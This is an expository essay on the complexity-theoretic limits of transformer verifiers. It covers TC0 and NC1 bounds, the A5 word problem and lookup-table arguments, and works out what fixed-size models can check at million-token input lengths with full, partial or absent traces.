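# Concrete length bounds for transformer verifiers: what a model of fixed size can check at realistic input lengths

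## Transformer verifiers, circuits and complexity classes

A transformer verifier is a neural network that reads a claim, with or without supporting work, and accepts or rejects it. The claim may be a theorem with a proposed proof, the result of a program with a record of its run, or another model's answer to a question. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive steps between reading its input and producing one piece of output, but some checks appear to need more successive steps as the input grows.

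Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, formalizes this mismatch in theorems. These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but every deployed model has a maximum input length. A concrete length bound gives specific numbers for the input length, layers and numerical precision at which a model can or cannot carry out the check. Deriving one requires some vocabulary from machine learning and the theory of circuits.

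### From tokens to a verdict

A transformer works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. AI Central's newsletter article *The Context Window* estimates that an English token averages about three-quarters of a word and that a 300-page book comes to roughly 100,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. It was 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1,000,000 tokens and can write up to 128,000 in one response, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *GPT-6 vs Claude vs Gemini*, from the Indian news site ABP Live, lists windows of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 and 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For these models, the input length n is therefore at most about a million, and its base-2 logarithm is at most about 20.

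A model's advertised context length is an upper limit on how much input it can use well. AI Central's *The million token models* reported that, among early-2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and Google's Gemini 26.3% on a test of tracking entities across a full million-token window.

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has an attention stage, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward stage, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In attention, each position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query q_i and the key k_j, divided by a scaling constant. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one,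 and position i receives the average of the value vectors from all positions j, weighted accordingly. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned parameters. In a decoder, the type of transformer used in today's chat models, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers of a transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes two ways to end it. The model can convert the vector at the last position into a probability and accept if that probability is at least one half, or it can output a new token, append it to the input and run again. The tokens it adds before deciding whether to accept form its chain of thought, and each requires one more forward pass.

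The difference matters because a single pass limits how many steps information can take. Each layer reads the results of the layer below, so information can take at most L steps through L layers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The model adds depth by writing a token and feeding it back in.

Layer counts are small next to context lengths. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives 32 layers for OLMo 7B, which has about seven billion parameters (learned numbers), and for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has about eight billion. It gives 80 layers for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All three models date from 2024, and anyone can download their parameters. Mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only a small fraction of the network for any one input, allow models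 with trillions of parameters, but *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that these designs do not in themselves add sequential depth.

### Circuits and three classes of problem

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes bits as input and produces one output bit. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from an input bit to the output bit. Depth corresponds to running time if every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

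A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling inputs of every length requires a circuit family, with one circuit C_n for each length n. Without further conditions, the circuits in a family can be unrelated to one another, which lets some families decide languages that no algorithm can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, give the example of a language that contains the string of n ones exactly when the n-th Turing machine halts. A circuit family can decide this language because there is only one such string for each n, so C_n can have the right answer built in. Uniformity rules this out by requiring a single program, with tightly limited resources, that prints C_n when given n. In the logspace-uniform version, the program's working memory grows only with the logarithm of n.

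Complexity classes group problems by how the size and depth of their circuits grow with the input length n. The three relevant here all allow polynomial size, meaning at most a constant times n^k gates for some fixed k.

**AC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Adding two n-bit numbers is an example, even though the method taught in school carries from right to left one column at a time. A carry enters a column exactly when some column further right has two ones and every column in between has at least one. A circuit can test all the possible starting columns at once with AND gates and combine the results with an OR. The fact that people usually solve a problem step by step is therefore weak evidence that it must be solved that way.

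**TC0** extends the constant-depth circuits of AC0 with threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed number. One such gate can decide whether a majority of n bits are ones. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot do this. TC0 circuits can also add or multiply n numbers, and divide one number by another. Chiang (2024) uses these results in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*.

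**NC1** contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with at most two inputs. An example is finding the truth value of a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), which is true. Chiang contrasts this with checking that the formula's brackets match, which a transformer can do at every length. Finding the truth value is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it with little computation.

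A logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can simulate a threshold gate, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists expect NC1 to be strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

### Why one forward pass is in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem connects the two vocabularies. Take a transformer with d layers in which every internal number has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c and d do not change with n. Then a logspace-uniform family of threshold circuits, of polynomial size and of depth

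3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d,

computes exactly what the transformer computes in one forward pass. The symbol d⊕ stands for the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n such numbers with the usual floating-point rounding, and it too is a constant. The input length n does not appear in the formula, so the depth is constant and the pass is in TC0.

He and colleagues restate the theorem with a context of polynomial length, so a problem of size n may come with, say, n² tokens of accompanying text. Supporting work written by someone else therefore counts as input. It makes the circuit for the verifier's single pass wider but no deeper.

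The proof rests on a lookup table. A function of only c log n bits has 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, a polynomial number. A circuit can hold one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit, with NOT gates in front. That makes depth 3, however complicated the function. Merrill and Sabharwal use such a table for the initial conversion of tokens into vectors, which accounts for the 3 at the front of the formula. They then go through a layer in rounds, each of which runs for all positions and all heads at the same time:

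1. For each pair of positions, compute the attention weight before normalisation. This is a lookup, of depth 3.
2. For each position, add up its n weights, at depth d⊕.
3. Divide each weight by that total and multiply it by the vector it applies to, another lookup of depth 3.
4. Add up the n weighted vectors, again at depth d⊕.
5. Combine the heads with the position's previous vector and apply the feed-forward stage, a last lookup of depth 3.

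Each layer takes 9 + 2d⊕ rounds, so d layers take d(9 + 2d⊕). Steps 2 and 4 need threshold gates because they sum over the whole input. If attention instead copies the vector from a single position, there is nothing to sum, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that AND, OR and NOT gates then suffice, which puts that variant in AC0.

The bound depends on the assumed precision. With a constant number of bits it tightens to AC0, but Chiang proved that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even with polynomially many bits. The argument uses little that is specific to transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture that parallelises as well will face similar limits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) later proved a TC0 bound for Mamba and related state-space models, whose layers are designed to carry a running state along the text.

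The theorem covers a single pass with a yes-or-no output or a choice among a fixed set of outputs, but not a model that conditions on tokens it generated earlier.

### The A5 word problem

One pass is in TC0, so arguing that it cannot do a particular check requires a problem that is probably outside TC0. The usual choice is a task in which five numbered balls sit in five places, a list of rearrangements is applied in order, and the solver must find where each ball ends up. The A5 word problem is this task restricted to even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. These make up 60 of the 120 ways to arrange five objects, and they form the group A5. The "word" is the list, and solving the problem means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as the whole list.

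A word of three permutations can be written in the notation of *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), where a string of five digits gives the arrangement.

| Move | What it does | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 12345 |
| First | Swaps the balls in places 1 and 2, and those in places 3 and 4 | 21435 |
| Second | Moves the ball in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 1 | 51234 |
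| Third | Swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, and those in places 2 and 5 | 24531 |

Given the three moves and the claim "24531", a verifier for this problem should accept. Exchanging the first two moves changes the result to 43215, so counting how often each move occurs is not enough.

A model that writes out the arrangement after every move solves the problem with n tokens of chain of thought. A circuit can solve it faster by multiplying neighbouring pairs of permutations, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on, because grouping does not affect the product. About a million permutations take 20 rounds, and each multiplication needs a small circuit of fixed size. The full circuit's depth grows with log n, which places the problem in NC1.

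Barrington (1986) proved that the problem is as hard as anything in NC1 in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, a doctoral thesis at MIT. The thesis shows how to turn any circuit of depth d with two-input gates into a list of at most 4^d instructions. Each instruction specifies one input bit and two permutations of five objects, one to apply if the bit is 1 and the other if it is 0. The product of the applied permutations is a chosen five-cycle (a permutation that sends all five objects round in one loop) when the circuit outputs 1, and the identity, which moves nothing, when it outputs 0.

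The construction works gate by gate. An input bit becomes one instruction, which applies the five-cycle if the bit is 1 and does nothing otherwise. For a NOT gate, the construction multiplies the last instruction by the inverse of the cycle, which swaps the two outcomes up to a relabelling.

The AND gate is the main step. Suppose one list yields α when its input is 1 and the identity when its input is 0, and another list does the same with β. The list for the gate runs these two in order, then versions of them that yield α⁻¹ and β⁻¹ instead. If either input is 0, its two contributions are identities and the other two cancel, so the product is the identity. If both are 1, the product is αβα⁻¹β⁻¹. For α = (1 2 3 4 5), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on round to 1, and β = (1 3 5 4 2), that product is (1 3 2 5 4). This is again a five-cycle, so the construction can continue at the next gate.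 An OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates.

Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the list by at most four, so a circuit of depth k log n gives at most 4^(k log n) = n^(2k) instructions, which is polynomial in n. Every permutation in the list is even, so once the input bits are filled in, the list is an instance of the A5 word problem.

Five objects are the fewest for which this works. If α and β commute, αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ is always the identity and the AND gate fails. The permutations of three or four objects do not all commute, but they form solvable groups, in which repeatedly applying αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ eventually leaves only the identity. Barrington proved that word problems over solvable groups reduce to counting modulo a fixed number, which TC0 circuits can do. The word problem is NC1-complete over every fixed non-solvable group, and A5 is the smallest such group. In their experiments,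 Merrill and colleagues compared A5 with two solvable groups that also have 60 elements, so that vocabulary size could not explain a difference in difficulty.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision solved the A5 word problem at every length in one forward pass, the problem would be in TC0. AC0 circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into the A5 word problem, so all of NC1 would be in TC0 too. Hence, if TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer solves the A5 word problem at every length in one pass.

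The same shuffle appears in tasks that a verifier might plausibly meet, such as following a program that repeatedly swaps entries of a five-element list, or a story in which five people trade coins. Merrill and colleagues also proved that working out a chess position from a list of moves is NC1-complete when each move gives only the starting and destination squares. Their proof translates every permutation of five objects into a fixed sequence of moves that rearranges five pieces.

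These results concern exact answers on every input as n grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal qualify their own theorem by noting that a log-precision transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

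## Decide what a class separation says about one fixed length

A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would show that the A5 word problem is outside TC0, but it would not settle whether a particular model can multiply 100,000 permutations in one forward pass. The reason is the order of "for every" and "there is" in the statement of the separation.

### The order of the quantifiers

For a given check, let S_d(n) be the smallest number of gates in any threshold circuit of depth d that gives the right verdict on every input of length n. Leaving uniformity aside, the check is in TC0 if

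there is a depth d and a polynomial p such that, for every n, S_d(n) ≤ p(n).

To place a check outside TC0 is to assert the negation:

for every depth d and every polynomial p, there is an n with S_d(n) > p(n).

The length is chosen after d and p, so it can depend on both. For depth 300 and p(n) = 10^30 × n^5, a bad length exists, but it could be 10^5 or 10^50. There must be infinitely many bad lengths, because if there were finitely many, a larger constant in p would eliminate them all. For the same reason, replacing the check with a trivial one at every length up to a million leaves it in the same class, so the class has no bearing on any one length.

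A lower bound can hold at infinitely many input lengths without holding at every length from some point on. Williams's *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* states a possible lower bound "for infinitely many n", which allows easy lengths in between. The A5 word problem has no such gaps, because a short list of permutations can be padded with identity permutations, so a circuit for long lists also handles shorter ones. For each depth and number of gates, there is therefore a single threshold length up to which a circuit can solve the problem and beyond which none can.

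If TC0 ≠ NC1, this threshold exists for every depth and gate count, but we can't locate it from the separation or from current lower bounds. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers have no superpolynomial lower bound for an explicit problem against general TC0 circuits, and no strong one even at depth three.

The same order of clauses matters in results about transformers. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, distinguish a family of models, one for each input length, from a single model that must handle every length. For arithmetic modulo a prime, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) proved in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* that for every maximum length n, some transformer evaluates all expressions of up to n symbols with a given confidence, meaning a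 fixed margin between the score of the chosen token and that of the runner-up. They also proved that no single transformer keeps that margin at all lengths. Both results hold with or without chain of thought, and they are compatible because the first lets the model depend on n.

We also can't conclude from a check's membership in a class that a transformer can run it at a given length. A check with circuits of 10^100 × n gates can be in TC0, though no machine will ever run one of those circuits. The theorem about forward passes converts transformers into threshold circuits, but not the reverse, so a small TC0 circuit for a check does not show that a given transformer, with its particular heads and weights, can carry out the check.

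### Two impossibility theorems at a million tokens

Qiao and colleagues' own theorems are useful specimens, since they need no unproved conjecture and the proofs contain enough detail to put numbers in.

One of them shows that a transformer that keeps q decimal places in all its calculations cannot compute, even with chain of thought, any function whose answer keeps changing as one block of the input repeats, such as the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1. At fixed precision, the model's encodings of the distance between tokens repeat with some period C. Once a block has repeated often enough, further copies either receive zero attention or push the softmax total past the largest number the format can hold, which sets all the weights in that head to zero. From then on, k copies and k − C copies give the same output.

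For L layers, the proof guarantees this collapse once the number of copies exceeds

C + 1 + L × C × (10^(2q) + 2).

With two decimal places the period can be as long as 628, so for 32 layers the formula gives about 201 million copies. With three decimal places it gives 2 × 10^11. Neither number of copies fits in a window of a million tokens. A model with that window may well fail at much shorter lengths, but this theorem gives no reason to expect that.

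The other theorem allows unlimited precision. If the input has n tokens and someone changes one of them, other than the last, the model's output scores move by at most

C_F × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C_F depends only on the model. This tends to zero, so any model with a fixed confidence margin must eventually overlook single-token changes that alter the answer. For 32 layers, however, (ln n)^31 / n keeps growing until n reaches e^31, about 3 × 10^13, and drops below 1 only near n = 10^68. At n = 100,000 it is about 10^28. Over the whole range of lengths that deployed models accept, the bound gets weaker as the input gets longer.

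Qiao and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they offer as validation of the theory. On arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators, they compared a model answering in one response with an agent that called the same model for one operation at a time. At 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 18 to 35 percentage points for the three models tested, including the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that these models make mistakes in long calculations when they answer in one response. It does little to support either theorem, because the expressions are far shorter than the lengths at which the theorems rule anything out.

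### The lookup-table objection

A sceptic can press the point further and argue that class separations are irrelevant to any deployed model:

1. A deployed verifier has a maximum input length, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs.
2. A circuit can hold a lookup table for any function of finitely many inputs. For n bits, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put such a table at depth n and size 2^O(n) (or depth 3, if gates may read any number of inputs).
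3. A transformer can hold a table too. Yu and colleagues proved that, given position codes, some transformer of any chosen precision memorises any finite set of inputs and answers without chain of thought.
4. Therefore some transformer performs the check correctly in a single pass at every length up to the maximum.

All four steps are correct, but the conclusion is about a transformer as large as the table requires, and the person making an estimate has a particular model in mind. Two counts show how soon a particular model becomes too small to hold the table.

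The first is a count of circuits, which goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, since each of the 2^n inputs can have either answer. In a circuit with s two-input gates, each gate computes one of 16 functions and draws its two inputs from at most n + s places, so there are at most (16(n + s)²)^s circuits. Dividing by s! removes the copies that differ only in how the gates are numbered. Unless s is about 2^n/n or more, there are far fewer circuits than functions, so most functions need about 2^n/n gates. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function.

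Suppose a forward pass uses at most 10^26 two-input gates, which is a generous limit for a very large model. Computing an arbitrary function of n bits can take about 2^n/n gates, which is about 1.06 × 10^26 when n = 93. A circuit of that size can therefore compute every function of its input only up to about 93 bits. That is about five tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000, at about 17 bits per token.

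The second count is stricter because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it cannot wire its gates freely. A trillion weights of 16 bits each have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, and for a fixed architecture each setting computes one function. The architecture can compute every function of n bits only if 2^n is at most 1.6 × 10^13. This condition holds for n = 43, which is less than three tokens of input, and fails for n = 44.

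Chain of thought does not help here if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because the weights then also determine every token it writes before its verdict. Yu and colleagues also showed, by a different argument, that for some sets of N inputs with arbitrary answers, a transformer of fixed precision needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to N, with or without chain of thought.

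They also proved that roughly N parameters are enough, but "roughly" conceals a great deal. For inputs of length L over T symbols, with weights of q decimal digits, their construction has on the order of

N × L × T^4 × ⌈L² ln²(NLT)/q⌉

parameters. Take all strings of 43 bits, five-digit weights and a leading constant of one, and the formula comes to about 300 million parameters for each entry in the table.

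A verifier never meets most strings, so a table could store only the inputs that actually occur, but the number of weights still limits its size. A trillion 16-bit weights can record at most 1.6 × 10^13 unrelated yes-or-no verdicts. Even a table that large would have no verdicts for proofs and traces that nobody has checked before, which are what a verifier is mainly useful for.

So the objection is true but useless for arbitrary functions at realistic lengths. Proof checking is a special function with a short description, and the counts do not rule out a small circuit for it. The answer depends on how large a circuit the particular check needs.

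### What a particular check needs

The A5 word problem shows how much a class separation can leave open at a fixed length. To multiply a list of a million permutations, a circuit can split it into blocks, look up the product of each block in a table, and repeat with the results. There are 60 possible permutations, so a table for blocks of k has 60^k rows, each with its own AND gate. Each round has depth 3.

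| Permutations in a block | Rounds | Circuit depth | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 6 | 18 | 7 × 10^22 |
| 16 | 5 | 15 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 100 | 3 | 9 | 7 × 10^181 |

With six rounds, this simple method handles a million permutations at depth 18 with fewer than 10^26 gates. This is consistent with the problem being the standard candidate for lying outside TC0, because for any fixed number of rounds r, the tables have 60^(n^(1/r)) rows, which outgrows every polynomial in n. With r = 6, the exponent n^(1/r) is only 10 at n = 10^6, but it reaches 100 at n = 10^12, where a single table would need about 10^178 rows.

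These sizes are for one simple design. A cleverer threshold circuit might be much smaller, and no known lower bound rules that out. The sizes also don't carry over directly to transformers, since a table of 6 × 10^17 rows has far more entries than a trillion weights can list one by one.

Results about Turing machines show the same contrast between tables and structure. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite set of rules. Qiao and colleagues say that a transformer memorises a Turing machine if it always gives the machine's final output, whether or not it reproduces the machine's steps. For any Turing machine, some transformer can do this on inputs of bounded length, but the resources required vary greatly.

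Suppose a machine runs for at most t = 1,000,000 steps and every unknown constant is one. If the transformer may write only a constant number of chain-of-thought tokens, the construction that Qiao and colleagues take from Yu and colleagues is again a lookup table, with depth exponential in t. With two symbols, that is 2^1,000,000 layers, a number with 301,030 digits.

A transformer can be very small if it may write out the steps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, constructed transformers that simulate the machine using a number of tokens proportional to t plus the input length. Depth and width both grow with log t, and the number of parameters grows with (log t)^3, which is about 8,000 here before multiplying by a constant that depends on the machine's rules. An earlier construction by Li and colleagues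 (2024) needs t × (log t)² parameters, about 400 million, because it stores problem-specific codes for the positions. Brösamle and Eckstein also wrote a program that compiles Turing machines into transformers, and they tested it on randomly generated machines.

In a variant of this design, the model periodically writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The number of parameters then depends on the machine's memory use instead of its running time.

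The small construction needs eight thousand parameters, rather than 2^1,000,000 layers, because it uses the machine's rules instead of ignoring them. But it doesn't help a verifier that must answer in one pass, because it takes a million or more tokens to carry out the million steps.

### Asymptotic results as evidence

Someone could conclude from all this that class separations are of no use to anyone with an actual model. That goes too far.

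Natural problems often have small constants. Neither the pairwise multiplication of permutations nor Barrington's translation involves an enormous one. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard state-tracking problems, the depth needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the length, closely matching their theory. The asymptotic form was therefore already visible at lengths short enough for experiments.

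Circuit depth is also independent of the machine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it is a property of the function computed, so nobody has to decide whether a normalisation step counts as a layer. Switching to other gates with a bounded number of inputs changes a circuit's size and depth by constant factors but does not change its class. A result about circuit classes can therefore still apply after the model that prompted it has been replaced.

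Another reason to discount the lookup table, apart from its size, is that each length can have its own unrelated table, whereas a trained verifier uses one set of weights for every length. If a check has no shallow method that works across lengths, training would have to find separate methods for different ranges of length, and examples of short proofs would do little to produce the methods needed for long ones. This argument concerns what training is likely to produce and proves nothing about what the weights could express.

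The best evidence on the other side comes from integer multiplication, where an asymptotically faster method becomes faster in practice at a size people can use. The Schönhage–Strassen method of 1971 takes about n log n log log n steps for n-digit numbers, against n^1.58 for the older Karatsuba method. With every constant set to one, the newer method should be faster from about 220 digits. According to Communications of the ACM, the standard software library switches to it only at a few hundred thousand digits, so the formulas without their real constants underestimate the crossover by a factor of a thousand or more.

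The n log n method that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced in 2019 is a more extreme case. Lemire (2019), a computer scientist writing on a personal blog, judged that it would need numbers with more digits than there are atoms in the universe to have a chance of being practical. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Mathematician Solves 48-Year-Old Problem, Finds New Way To Multiply* (2019) puts the length at which the method reaches its stated efficiency at 2^1729 digits, or about 10^520. The news item quotes a much looser guess of billions or trillions of digits, or far more: "We really have no idea at this point." The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since an algorithm can become useful at lengths far below those at which its proof guarantees it. But if experts can be this unsure about an algorithm they can read line by line, a statement that only says some length exists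 deserves very little weight as a prediction about n = 100,000.

More recent results have the same problem. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Google published a factoring algorithm in November 2026 that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described as important in theory but of no practical use for breaking encryption.

A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables n. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Researchers had relied on that hypothesis much as the transformer results rely on TC0 ≠ NC1, so its refutation is a reason for some caution about TC0 ≠ NC1. But a standard conjecture can turn out false and change little at the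 sizes people use. At a thousand variables, the new exponent is only about three times smaller than n, before accounting for unknown constants.

Some lower bounds include explicit constants, so we can calculate their thresholds. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), OpenAI published a proof on November 24, 2026 that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The bound is 2.8 million operations for n = 1,000, and from n = 17 it exceeds n², the number of entries in the result.

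The same paper contains a lower bound for checking whether all the entries in a list are different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives it as n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Specialists had sought a bound of this kind for general Boolean circuits since the early 1970s. But if a were 0.01, the factor (log n)^a would be only 1.03 for a list of a million items. Unlike the matrix bound, this one can't be used in an estimate at a stated size until someone works out its constants.

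## Work out how much of the check is serial

How serial a check is depends on what the verifier gets to read. Checking a program that runs for a million steps takes almost no serial work if the verifier can read a record of every step, but it may take a great deal if the verifier can read only the result. An estimate therefore starts with a description of the checking task, before any count of layers or gates.

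### Specify the task

The description has to cover what the verifier reads, how many steps the computation takes, how much information passes from one step to the next (the state), and what counts as an error.

Suppose a program keeps five numbers in a list and swaps two of them on each line, much like the code example from Merrill and colleagues. The list starts as 12345, and the claim is that it ends as 24153.

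| Line | Places swapped | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 32145 |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | 35142 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 53142 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 53412 |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 53421 |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | 23451 |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | 24351 |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | 24153 |

The verifier always reads the program and the claim. It may get all, some or none of the trace, which is the last column.

There are eight steps here because each line runs once. In general, the count is of steps executed rather than lines of text, so a loop that runs these eight lines 125,000 times counts as a million swaps. This count is only an upper limit on how serial the check is. Each run of the eight lines moves the five numbers round a single cycle, so every fifth run restores the original list. Since 125,000 is a multiple of five, the million swaps end at 12345, and a verifier that uses this pattern can skip nearly all of them. The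 same shortcut isn't available for a program with a million separately chosen swaps.

The state is the current list, which has 120 possible values and so fits in 7 bits. There are ten possible swaps, so each swap fits in 4 bits.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier's error, because a verifier that rejects everything is right about 119 of the 120 lists that could be claimed. It is better to set separate limits on how often the verifier accepts false claims and rejects true ones, and to say whether those limits hold for every input or on average over a stated source of inputs.

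### A full trace

Given the whole last column, the verifier can check that each list follows from the one above by the stated swap. It also checks the first line against 12345 and the last list against the claim. None of these comparisons depends on the result of another, so a circuit can make them all at once and join the results with one AND gate. A trace that starts from 12345 and ends at the false result 24531 must contain an illegal swap, because legal swaps would lead to the correct result.

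Each line has 120 × 10 = 1,200 legal combinations of old list and swap, each with one correct new list. A lookup table with 1,200 AND gates covers them. Checking a million-line program therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^9 AND gates, and the depth is 4 however long the program is.

The Cook–Levin theorem extends this from lists of five numbers to any computation. MIT's lecture slides *NP-Complete Problems and the Cook-Levin Theorem* lay out a Turing machine's run as a grid, or tableau. Each row holds the machine's complete configuration at one step: the symbols on the tape, the head's position and the internal state. At most three cells differ from one row to the next. For example, if the machine is in state q1, reads b, writes c and moves left into state q2, the cells "a q1 b" become "q2 a c".

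A verifier can thus compare every window two rows high and three columns wide with a fixed list of legal windows. It also compares the first row with the input and looks for an accepting state in the last row. The key lemma in the proof is that if the first row is correct and every window is legal, then every row follows from the one before. The lemma is proved by induction down the rows, but the verifier does not have to repeat the induction, because it needs only an AND over all the windows.

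This is why weak verifiers can check proofs of hard statements. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013) recall in *Small Depth Proof Systems* that AC0 circuits can verify proofs for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Yet AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one of their constructions, the proof lists the states that a simple machine passes through, and the circuit flags each pair of neighbouring states that does not fit the input symbol between them. Each flag depends on a fixed number of bits, so the circuit needs a gate that reads the whole list only to combine the flags.

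*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of deduction. It represents a deduction as a path through a graph, where an edge means that one statement implies the next. Checking a proposed path is in TC0 because a circuit can look up all the edges at once. Finding a path is NL-complete, so it is probably outside TC0, and it becomes P-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time) when some conclusions need several premises together.

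The paper extends the result to transformers using a lemma in which the length of the model's vectors grows polynomially with the input. A deployed model's vectors have a fixed length, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular model can check a long path.

### A trace with gaps

Suppose the trace gives only the lists after lines 4 and 8. The verifier has to redo lines 1 to 4 to confirm 53412, and lines 5 to 8 to confirm 24153. It can check both stretches at once, because the trace supplies the starting list for the second one. Within each stretch, it still has to do four steps in series.

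In general, a gap of k steps leaves a word problem of length k. The table compares circuits that use lookup tables throughout, for a program with a million separately chosen swaps.

| Lists in the trace | Lines to redo in each stretch | Circuit depth | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every line | 1 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^9 |
| After every 20th line | 20 | 10 | 7 × 10^11 |
| Only the final claim | 1,000,000 | 21 | 7 × 10^21 |

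In the middle row, the circuit looks up the product of each block of five swaps, then uses a second table to combine four such products. Five swaps always make an odd permutation, so each product has 60 possible values and the second table has 60^4 rows, about 13 million. The last row uses the earlier six-round design with blocks of ten. These sizes are only upper limits.

The longest gap matters more than the number of gaps or their average length. If a trace gives the first 500,000 lists and then skips to the last one, the verifier must still redo half a million swaps in a row.

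The check can also stay shallow when gaps grow with n. A table for log n swaps has 10^(log n) rows, or about n^3.3, which is polynomial in n. Two rounds of tables can bridge (log n)² swaps, and r rounds can bridge (log n)^r. For a million lines, log n is about 20, which is the gap in the table's middle row.

### A bare claim

Without a trace, the verifier has only the eight swaps and the claim 24153. If it can reliably judge such a claim in one pass, we can also use it to find the answer by running it on all 120 possible lists in parallel and outputting the one it accepts. The resulting circuit is 120 times larger but only slightly deeper. So if no shallow circuit can solve the problem, none can verify a bare answer either.

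This argument relies on there being few possible answers, so it fails when the answer is long and serves as its own evidence. For example, Krebs and colleagues note that an AC0 circuit can check whether given values make a Boolean formula true, although finding such values is NP-complete. The circuit needs no trace because it can insert the values in each clause. Trying every candidate would take 2^n copies of the verifier for n variables.

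Allowing the verifier some errors does not help much on the A5 word problem. A theorem used by He and colleagues, which Miles and Viola proved in 2013 assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, compares random lists of permutations that have a fixed claimed product with random lists that may have any product. For every k, there are infinitely many lengths n at which no TC0 circuit of size n^k accepts the two kinds of list at rates more than n^(−k) apart. At those lengths, a one-pass verifier of that size accepts true and false claims about random lists almost equally often.

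The swap program is a little easier to check. Eight swaps always make an even permutation, so a verifier can reject the 60 lists that are odd permutations without following any of the swaps. This would catch the false claim 24135 but not 24531, which is even.

### Which reasoning chains can a one-pass grader check?

The same distinctions apply to the models that developers use to grade reasoning during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, from a process reward, which adds up scores for the individual steps. The score for step t may depend on the problem and on all steps up to t. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) formalizes this by running a verifier on every prefix of the chain. A chain of a thousand steps then needs a thousand runs, but they can run in parallel because the whole chain is already written.

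He and colleagues use this to work out which chains a process reward model can grade if it scores a trace in one pass. Their argument, which they offer as discussion and not as a theorem, goes as follows:

1. A one-pass grader is a shallow circuit.
2. If each step is a shallow consequence of the input and a bounded number of earlier steps, the grader can check every step locally and join the results with an AND.
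3. If only serial work can bridge the gap between two steps, a one-pass grader cannot grade the second step, because it would have to redo that work.
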